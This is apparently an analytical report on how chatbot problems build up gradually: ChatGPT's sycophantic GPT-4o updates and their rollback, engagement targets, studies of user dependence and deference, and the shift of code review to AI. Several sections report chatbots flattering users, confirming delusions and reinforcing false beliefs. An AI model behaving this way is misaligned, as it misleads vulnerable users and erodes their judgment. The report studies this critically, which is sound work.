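OpenAI rolled HH back to a version from late March, which its staff called GG. Judging by the dates, this was probably the update of 27 March, which OpenAI described in its release notes as more intuitive and collaborative. OpenAI said the restored version had "more balanced behavior".

Altman had been less reassuring, writing on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that those updates included GG. Both descriptions could be true, since GG could be more balanced than HH and still flatter people too much. Neither of OpenAI's two posts gives a sycophancy score for either version, so readers cannot tell how much of the problem the rollback removed.

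Some signs of trouble appeared before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Because GG came out only at the end of that month, some of the behaviour may well have come from earlier versions.

Unlike the complaints about HH, these emails came from people who were delighted with the product and who would probably have looked like successes in a return-rate metric. OpenAI's investigators could not tell how common such conversations were, because they were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of psychological distress. The company later estimated that a small fraction of 1% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a share too small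 to stand out in an average rating.

Going back further than GG would also have meant giving up more than going back from HH to GG. The March update had improved GPT-4o at mathematics, science and coding, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. When the same update brings better coding and a more flattering tone, restoring an older version removes both. Each later update adds more improvements, so the longer a problem goes unnoticed, the more a developer gives up by rolling back.

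GG therefore became the default again. People kept having the kind of conversations that had worried OpenAI's leaders in March, and for some the consequences were so severe that their families later sued.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new default model, GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Staff were already working on protections for vulnerable users in June, when Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, gave a presentation on them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute OpenAI's growing understanding to its research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the HH episode, and reports of troubling conversations it received online and by email.

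This is some evidence against the strong version of the legibility-gap reply, that developers correct only what is visible, traceable and embarrassing. Research contributed to the correction, and the company reduced a behaviour that had built up over several updates. But public reports also contributed, and the correction took more than four months from GG's first release, compared with a few days for HH.

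Outside researchers found that GPT-5 handled mental health better than GPT-4o. In October 2025 the non-profit Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found that it was better at detecting mental health issues and gave advice suited to a particular condition, where GPT-4o had tended to recommend a crisis line. GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, though OpenAI said it had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable. The MIT researchers also found a significant improvement in simulated mental health crises, but GPT-5 did less well when a user described feeling addicted to chatbots.

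The two weaknesses are relevant here because both concern harm that develops slowly. These studies also looked at crises, so they can't show whether GPT-5 gave franker opinions on an ordinary user's essay or business plan. OpenAI's figures for later models mostly measure factual accuracy, and a model can get its facts right and still praise a bad plan. The company said that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model from May 2026, made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine and law (Axios, *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, 2026). It also reported that responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with the later GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

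Many users disliked GPT-5's restraint and found the model cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had planned to shut down GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but users protested, and within days Altman promised to keep GPT-4o for paying customers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, quotes his reply on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o".

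OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic model in April and restored one in August, both times within days of public complaints. The company evidently responded to what its most vocal users disliked, but those users could dislike a safer model as easily as a flattering one. This is evidence against relying on public complaints to correct slow drift, particularly where people have grown attached to what changed.

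OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that feedback from its fans had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot was. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it, because only paying customers had access. Quiroz-Gutierrez calculated that 0.1% was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Using the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI last reported, it would be 800,000.

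Users protested again, sending thousands of messages during a live interview with Altman, and some tried to build their own copies of the model. This time OpenAI did not give in. It had less to lose because most people had moved to newer models. The newer models' greater warmth is not necessarily a return to sycophancy, since a friendly adviser can still disagree.

### The goal of more daily users

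OpenAI set out its official position on engagement in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, shortly before it launched GPT-5. "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well," the company wrote. It said it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came for, and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign of success. The post also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI acknowledged that it watched whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, which it took as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

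Two months later, in October, Turley told all employees that OpenAI was in a "Code Orange", under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

The memo doesn't strictly contradict the August post, since a company can seek more daily users by improving its product, without trying to keep each of them online longer. But by April OpenAI had learned that a model could bring people back more often and still have to be withdrawn. A daily-user target gives staff a reason to prefer such a model, and any check on that preference has to come from elsewhere, such as the new sycophancy tests.

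Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) argues that making the model less sycophantic lowered engagement, and that OpenAI then spent much of the second half of the year looking for ways to raise it again without bringing the old problems back. The newsletter gives no figures that isolate this effect, and its author disclosed that his partner works at Anthropic. Competition from Google's Gemini, which grew from 450 million to 650 million monthly users between July and October, could also have contributed to ChatGPT's slower growth.

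The competition fits Kulveit and his co-authors' argument that a firm that holds back loses ground to one that doesn't. But it doesn't prove that safety and growth always conflict. In early 2026, just before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, Altman told staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder.

In December 2025 Altman raised OpenAI's alert level to "code red" and told staff to put ChatGPT ahead of side projects. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that his memo called for "better use of user signals", including the one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o so sycophantic. They also report that training on such signals had significantly increased daily use, and that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of that training.

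He may be right. By then OpenAI had built tests that it lacked in April, and user approval can be a useful training signal if other signals balance it. But the rollback did not change the underlying incentive. OpenAI withdrew one model trained on user approval, and about seven months later its chief executive asked for more of that training.

### Advertising and companion apps

How a chatbot earns money affects how much its developer gains from engagement. Longer chats with a subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee cost the company more and bring in no extra money, whereas a free user who sees advertisements brings in more with each visit.

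Altman has changed his public position on advertising. In 2024 he said that he liked having a simple business in which users paid and were not the product, and he called a chatbot that nudged people towards particular purchases a dystopian vision. In June 2025 he said that OpenAI had no current plans for advertisements, and that letting payments alter the chatbot's answers would destroy trust. Later that year, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*, OpenAI was exploring advertisements for free users and considering whether to personalise them with what ChatGPT remembered from earlier conversations. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the code red had delayed the advertising plans. By October of that year, EPIC (2025), a US privacy organisation, was also raising concerns about how Meta, which already depends on advertising, would make money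 from its AI assistant.

The concern is that advertising would give a developer more to lose by correcting a sycophantic model. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it probably gave up some daily visits, and if ChatGPT had been funded by advertising, those visits would also have been direct revenue. None of this establishes that advertising had made any chatbot more sycophantic.

Companion apps have an even stronger reason to encourage attachment, because the relationship is what they sell. OpenAI encountered this in 2020, when the companion app Replika was using its technology. Many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. An app can keep customers by charging for something they already feel unable to give up, and this need not look like a malfunction.

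Some OpenAI staff noticed the pattern and objected. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested the underlying model with questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Krueger later said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

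OpenAI thus restricted a gradual and profitable kind of attachment after internal debate, apparently without a public scandal of its own. This supports the optimist's view, although Replika made most of the profits. In October 2025, with growth now a priority, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. He argued that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and it planned to verify ages and consult outside experts. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it was still working on the adult version. The company may simply have had better safeguards by the time it relaxed the rule, but it also had much more to gain from doing so.

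### Abrupt and gradual changes compared

ChatGPT's history includes several changes that OpenAI later reversed or reduced, and they came to its attention in different ways.

| Change | How OpenAI learned of it | What it did for OpenAI | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra flattery in HH, April 2025 | Testers before launch, then public complaints | Raised return rates, then brought ridicule | Prompt edit and rollback within about five days |
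| Flattery in GG and perhaps earlier versions | Enthusiastic emails in March 2025, later research and reports | Earlier 2025 updates had raised usage | Less validating default model in August 2025 |
| Faulty update to o4-mini, a smaller model, June 2025 | Automated monitoring | No known benefit | Rollback in less than a week |
| Offers and teasers that invite another message | Employees and journalists objected by about late 2025 | Apparently meant to bring daily visits | Reduced in updates of March and May 2026 |

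Optimists take the HH case to show that public complaints can override commercial metrics. Every number OpenAI had consulted favoured the update, yet a weekend of mockery was enough to reverse it. Sceptics reply that the complaints reversed only the change from GG to HH, which users could see from one day to the next, and left the flattery already in GG. Both are right about April, so the later changes are more useful for telling the two views apart.

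The June rollback of o4-mini supports the optimist's view. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company withdrew the update because its monitoring tools detected an increase in content flags, apparently without any public outcry. Still, this failure was relatively easy to correct, because the change was recent, OpenAI was already counting the flags, and it gained nothing obvious by leaving the update in place.

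ChatGPT's teasers are harder for a sceptic to dismiss. The Decoder, summarising a report by The Information, wrote that ChatGPT had started to follow a single answer with several suggestions for continuing, a standard way to increase engagement, and that some OpenAI staff objected. In March 2026 the company reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as promises to reveal three more things, and the default model released in May asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. A gradual, engagement-friendly habit thus became less common without any identifiable incident. OpenAI has not explained why it made the changes. The habit was irritating as well as profitable, and users could quote it, so it would have been easier to complain about than a chatbot that agreed with them slightly too often.

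Sycophancy tests could also make that kind of agreement easier to notice, depending on how OpenAI uses them. A test that compares each model only with its predecessor would probably catch another HH, but it could miss a rise in sycophancy spread over five updates. A fixed limit on the score could catch both. In its May 2025 postmortem, OpenAI promised to include the tests in its launch process but did not say whether it would compare scores with the previous model's or with a fixed limit.

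## Dependence and deference measured across many conversations

In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders could not tell how many people were having the intense conversations with ChatGPT that some users had described to them in emails. An incident can show that something happened to one person or on one day, but not how common it is. To measure that, several research teams have now counted signs of dependence on chatbots and of deference, in which people let a chatbot judge or decide for them. Few of the conversations they counted would have become incidents, because most users seem to have been content with them.

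### What Anthropic's researchers counted

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed count, based on 1,499,397 randomly chosen consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. Their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Sharma and colleagues call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could wrongly tell this person that the land is degraded scrub, pressure them into thinking that economic needs should come first, or draft a public comment that misstates their views. Deferring to an expert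 does not count as disempowerment in itself. Neither does losing a skill, unless people needed that skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values.

Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could disempower the user. They rated each of three kinds as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe |
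|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot supports doubtful beliefs or gives biased information | The chatbot confirms delusions or makes information up |
| Value judgment distortion | The user regularly asks the chatbot what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the chatbot |
| Action distortion | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

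They also rated four *amplifying factors* that they expected to make disempowerment more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, being attached to it, relying on it to get through the day, and being vulnerable, for instance in a crisis. Disempowerment potential generally became more common as these factors became more severe.

To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded those with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical tasks, which left 110,233. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated these and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers sorted into clusters. To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 other conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%.

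This check is better evidence for the broad patterns than for the counts of rare cases. The researchers found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of all conversations, or roughly 1,140. If Opus had wrongly rated one in 200 screened conversations as severe, it would have added about 550 false cases, nearly half the total. A test on 50 conversations cannot rule out an error rate that small. The screening step probably lowered the counts, since in a separate test it discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture, not high-precision estimates.

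### How common deference was

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for value judgment distortion and for action distortion was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion.

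The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential of some kind varied widely by subject, from about 8% on relationships and lifestyle to about 5% on health or on society and culture, and less than 1% on software development. These percentages include moderate cases, so they are not comparable with the 0.076%. Software development accounted for about 40% of all use, which keeps the overall average low.

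In one cluster of conversations, users asked Claude what to write to someone they were attracted to, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and Claude supplied the exact wording and told them how many hours to wait before sending it. In another, people asked for instructions before almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. The sign of dependence is how often a person asks, so a screenshot of any one of these answers would look unremarkable.

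Claude might have distorted some users' views of reality, mostly by agreeing too emphatically with what they already believed and seldom by inventing facts. These users had usually asked for that agreement and then built on it, so in most of these clusters the problem grew as the conversation went on.

Besides measuring the potential for harm, the researchers looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations they found signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% that a user had acted against their own values. Some people had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of beliefs that Claude had confirmed. Others had sent messages that Claude drafted and regretted it at once. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message may not return to tell the chatbot. They are also the least certain in the study, because the researchers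 had only a handful of real examples on which to check this part of the method.

### User approval and the rise during 2025

Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, of any of the three kinds, got a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values got a thumbs-up less often than average, probably because the researchers used regret as one sign of these cases.

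The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply. But they suggest that complaints would be a poor way to detect this problem. People may complain about a message they regret, but they are unlikely to complain about a false belief they have adopted, because they generally don't know that it is false.

Training on these ratings would also be risky, as OpenAI found with the flattering version of GPT-4o. The researchers tested this with a *preference model*, which predicts which responses people will prefer and is used to provide a reward signal. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 32 responses to each, and used an ordinary Anthropic preference model to choose the best. The chosen responses were disempowering about as often as the rest. This preference model had learned to favour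 honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may be why it did not favour deference as users apparently did, but it did little to discourage deference either.

The December sample covers one week and can't show change over time, so the researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share also rose within the six riskiest subjects, so the increase didn't come only from people talking about those subjects more.

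This is the study's only direct evidence of slow drift, and it is weak because the people who give feedback may have changed. Suppose users rate 100 conversations a month, 50 of them because Claude failed at a task, and 5 of the 100 have disempowerment potential. If a better model halves the failures and nothing else changes, users rate 75 conversations, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 6.7% although the number is still 5. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. The rise began around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but continued over several months, which suggests that the new models were not the only cause.

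A frozen baseline requires both a fixed measuring instrument and a fixed population. The researchers had a fixed instrument, because they applied the same classifier to every month, but they didn't have a fixed population. Ordinary conversations would have been a better sample than rated ones, but Anthropic keeps them for only a limited time. Deleting old conversations protects users' privacy but makes a gradual change harder to reconstruct once someone thinks to look for it.

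### Individual and societal disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues measured disempowerment as something that happens to one person in one situation. In their sense, someone with little money or freedom is not disempowered if they can still understand their circumstances and act on their values. Gradual disempowerment would change the circumstances themselves, leaving people with fewer ways to influence the economy, the state and culture.

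Individual disempowerment and gradual disempowerment could each happen without the other. A worker who loses her job to an AI system may understand what has happened and know what she wants. A man whose chatbot has convinced him that his neighbours are spying on him may live in a country that still depends on his labour and his vote. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much individual disempowerment.

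They do propose a link. They expect people to compete first with teams of people and AI assistants, and only later with AI systems working alone. If the people on these teams let the AI settle questions of value, the teams' work may express values those people do not hold. If the teams are also faster or more capable, they will take over work from people who do not use AI. More and more of what matters in the economy and culture would then reflect the wrong values, while people still appeared to be in charge.

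The December figures give this claim little support so far, because it depends on what happens at work and deference was most common in private life. But the study would have missed much of what happens at work, because the screening step removed purely technical tasks and action distortion covers only decisions that involve someone's values. A company could leave thousands of technical choices to Claude, and its staff could lose the skill to make them, without adding to any of these counts.

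Deference in private life could also weaken people's ability to restrain institutions. In Kulveit's account, they do this partly by voting, boycotting, teaching and criticising, all of which depend on their own judgment. A chatbot that moved millions of people's judgments in the same direction would weaken this check even if they all kept their jobs. Sharma and colleagues did not measure whether Claude pushes people in a common direction, and they studied only one developer's product.

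### Small groups within large averages

OpenAI had begun to measure emotional attachment a year earlier. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection and pet names. They concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to encourage attachment. They also surveyed users in mid-November 2024 and received 4,076 responses. Of these, 2,333 came from randomly chosen voice users and 1,743 from heavy voice users, who had been among the 1,000 most active on at least one day.

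The two groups gave similar survey answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset when its voice or personality changed, but only a minority in either group thought of it as a friend. Among about 6,000 heavy users, most set off most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Users in the top tenth set them off regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations.

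Phang and colleagues also followed these heavy users for up to three months. The emotional signs stayed level or declined in most of them and increased in a small minority. This is evidence that heavy chatbot use does not always make people steadily more attached, at least over a few months. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else in the users' lives caused the increases.

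A company that watches only averages will have trouble finding such a group. If 0.15% of users went from the bottom to the top of a five-point scale of attachment, the average across all users would rise by 0.006 points. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's joint research summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, also concludes that the effects on this small group "may not be noticeable when averaging overall platform trends".

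In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users had conversations in a given week that indicated heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. A further 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, each 0.15% share would be about 1.2 million people, and the 0.07% share about 560,000. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare. The estimates also don't show how many of these people would have been in the same state without ChatGPT.

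OpenAI published its estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which also reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped reduce responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. That figure describes ChatGPT's answers, and users may stay attached to the chatbot even if its answers improve. But OpenAI also classed emotional reliance as a safety risk and trained ChatGPT to discourage users from becoming exclusively attached to it, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. By then the press had been reporting on severe cases for months, so OpenAI did not make this correction on the basis of measurement alone.

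### Whether chatbots cause the attachment

We can't tell from counts whether chatbots make people dependent or dependent people seek out chatbots. A randomised trial can separate the two if the researchers randomise the right variable. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which MIT and OpenAI asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

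People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they saw other people less. But participants chose how long to chat, so chatting may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have chatted more. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

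The randomised comparisons gave some unexpected results. After allowing for time spent, people with the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than those who used text. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than freely chosen ones, but to less dependence. Heavy users who kept to impersonal topics tended to become more dependent, so a company that looked for dependence only in emotional conversations could miss some of it. But most participants used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day, and at the end of the first week they scored 1.45 on average on a dependence scale that starts at 1. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

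A newer experiment, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), changed the chatbot's behaviour more directly. It adjusted a model's internal activity to make its behaviour more or less relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions increased every measure of attachment, including how sad people felt when the week's conversations ended and how much they wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions. Here the chatbot's design did cause attachment. According to Sharma and colleagues, neither this experiment nor another randomised trial, in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice, found any discernible long-term benefit to users' well-being.

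Two findings from the experiment suggest that such a change could be hard to notice. Attachment was strongest when the model was moderately relationship-seeking, and weaker at the extreme. If commercial chatbots work the same way, the version people mock for being too affectionate may not be the one they find hardest to leave. People also enjoyed the relationship-seeking model less over time while growing more attached to it, so falling satisfaction scores could hide rising attachment. Kirk and colleagues point out that this is not necessarily a bad sign, since long human relationships also lose their novelty as attachment deepens.

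Users may not notice the change in themselves. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) found 45 participants whose measured attachment to AI had increased during the study. 21 of them disagreed that they had become emotionally attached, citing the AI's unnatural style or limited emotional intelligence. They may have been right if the scale was measuring habit or usefulness, but a company that only asked its users whether they were attached would not have counted them as attached.

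Over longer periods the evidence is only observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other people. The study corrected statistically for the many users who did not answer the second survey, but it did not assign people to use a companion, so the result may arise because unhappy people are more likely to keep using one. Of the 439 who answered again, 108, about a quarter, no longer used chatbots at all.

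### A signal on Reddit in 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic could study conversations that outsiders cannot read. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked how much an outsider could have learned from public posts. They collected 137,154 posts from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, dated December 2022 to November 2025, and sorted them by theme with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that describes each text by a few features from a long list.

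Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support, and posts about feeling attached to it, both began to rise in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Therapy posts rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Attachment posts rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025, the month of the GPT-4o rollback. On a forum with a median of 107 posts a day, 3.8% is about four a day, so an ordinary reader could easily have missed the trend. Dai and colleagues do not claim that GPT-4o caused it, since OpenAI released other features around the same time.

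The researchers then tested whether a monitoring system could have noticed the rise as it happened. Their system, called PuLSE, works in three steps.

1. It learns a set of features from the posts so far, and learns a new set whenever the old one no longer describes incoming posts well.
2. Someone chooses which features to watch.
3. It compares each watched feature's frequency with its past frequency, and raises an alert once there is strong evidence of growth of more than 5%. The statistical test keeps the chance of ever raising a false alert to at most 10%.

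When PuLSE was run on the old posts in order, it raised its first alert on 29 October 2024, about six months before the rollback. The alert was for therapy, not attachment. When the system used only the features it had learned by March 2023, it never raised one, probably because those features captured later posts about therapy poorly. This complicates the case for frozen baselines, because a measure fixed too early may not detect what people have started doing since.

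Dai and colleagues also had the benefit of hindsight, since they chose to watch therapy because they already knew it had become important. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, and in 2024 few people would have seen a reason to investigate them. Someone using the system then would have had to pick the worrying trend out of 64 features, many of them about topics like login problems. The public already had some awareness of AI therapy. Dai and colleagues cite a Washington Post article about it from 25 October, four days before the alert, though they note that most such coverage relied on personal stories and could not show how widespread the practice was.

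Users' attachment to GPT-4o had been building for over a year, but it became an incident only in August 2025, when OpenAI attempted a correction by replacing the model with GPT-5. In the following week, at least 406 of 1,332 complaints about the change on r/ChatGPT (about 30%) involved emotional support or attachment, although OpenAI's economists estimated that such uses made up only about 2% of ChatGPT messages. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes users who called GPT-4o a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and suggests reading their protests as grief.

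Dai and colleagues conclude that the information was there "if anyone had been paying attention". OpenAI was paying some attention. In August 2024 it published a short section on emotional reliance in its safety report on GPT-4o. In October and November, around the time of the hypothetical alert, it was running classifiers on ChatGPT conversations and surveying users. It published the trial with MIT in March 2025, but still released the flattering update to GPT-4o a month later.

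OpenAI has since worked on making ChatGPT better at recognising risks that become clear only over time, and acknowledges that the signs can be "buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". So far this work covers only self-harm and harm to others, so it would not detect someone who asks ChatGPT every evening what to say to their partner.

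## Quiet delegation of work and decisions

Anthropic's count of deference left out purely technical tasks. The concern in those tasks is quiet delegation, where people hand over work and decisions to AI bit by bit. Software teams are a good place to look for it because they record who wrote and checked each change.

### How a team could hand over its code

Suppose a small team maintains the software a city uses to bill residents for water. A programmer proposes each change as a *pull request*, a colleague reviews it, and someone merges it into the shared code. The team could hand over control in five stages.

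1. *Drafting.* An AI system writes some of the changes, and a colleague reads every line. Most mistakes turn up in review, before any resident gets a wrong bill.
2. *Lighter checking.* The changes are usually good, so reviewers skim them and approve more of them without comment. A fault can now reach the public. If the software overcharges everyone who moved house in March, that is an incident, and the team corrects it by undoing the change.
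3. *Automated checking.* The team has more changes than it can read, so a second AI system reviews them and people look only at the ones it flags. A fault that both systems miss can also cause an incident.
4. *Fading skill.* Nobody on the team has worked through the billing rules for a year, and the person who knew them best has left. No incident marks this stage. The team may discover the loss only during an outage that it can't fix alone.
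5. *Lock-in.* The city wants to charge poorer households differently and learns that its staff can't make the change without AI. This could end in a public dispute, but the city might also settle for whatever the AI system does easily, and then nobody would have a failure to report.

Developers quickly correct incidents like those in the second and third stages. But undoing one bad change doesn't reduce how much a team has delegated, and adding another automated reviewer in response increases it. The stages apply outside software too. In a benefits office, an appeal can expose one wrong decision, but if the AI system applies a rule slightly too strictly to everyone, few people may appeal.

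Reviewers can end up checking less without being careless. If reading a change takes 20 minutes and 1 in 10 changes has a fault, a careful reviewer finds a fault about every three hours. If only 1 in 200 does, the same reviewer finds one about every 67 hours, and nearly all the reading looks wasted.

The number of faults that reach the public also depends on how many changes there are. Suppose the team used to merge 100 changes a month, 10 of them faulty, and reviewers caught 9. It now merges 1,000 a month, 5 of them faulty, and nobody reads them. Each change is 20 times less likely to be faulty, but five faults a month now reach the public instead of one.

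### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company through something like the first three stages. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company put no limit on what staff could spend on AI tools. The researchers studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

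The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of this increase. The main estimate, which adjusts for company-wide changes, is that developers' output rose to about 1.5 times its previous level after they took up AI. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

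Code review changed more than the company could see from its target. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. The total volume of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

Staff reviewed more code than before, even though they reviewed a smaller share of it. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the percentages apply to those volumes, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

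He and colleagues found no sudden loss of quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and in the two weeks after merging AI-written code they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is evidence that the company delegated without much immediate harm. But these measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain, and the company may have been more likely to label safer changes as AI-written.

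The study also complicates the second stage of the water-billing example, in which reviewers relax because the AI does well. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review, and after the target was in place they received about 9% more comments. Reviewers did not seem to trust AI-written code more than other code. They had too much of both to review, which suggests that overload can reduce review even when reviewers do not trust the AI more.

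Part of the handover was open, because someone must have decided to send pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which the company began doing late in the study. The rest followed from an output target that did not include review. The company was unusually favourable to AI, so other firms may have changed less.

Public projects show a similar decline in comments. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined AI-related code from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, review comments per thousand lines fell by 64% on pull requests with detectable AI use and by 54% on the others. Excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk, people still reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use. Reviewers may have paid less attention to each line, but they may also have found less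 to criticise, or the code may have become wordier.

### What Anthropic has handed to Claude

AI developers have delegated more work to AI than most firms have. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into production in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts the lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, which include scripts and experiments. By comparison, a study in *Science* found that AI had written about 29% of recent Python functions by US programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub (cited in Fortune, 2026).

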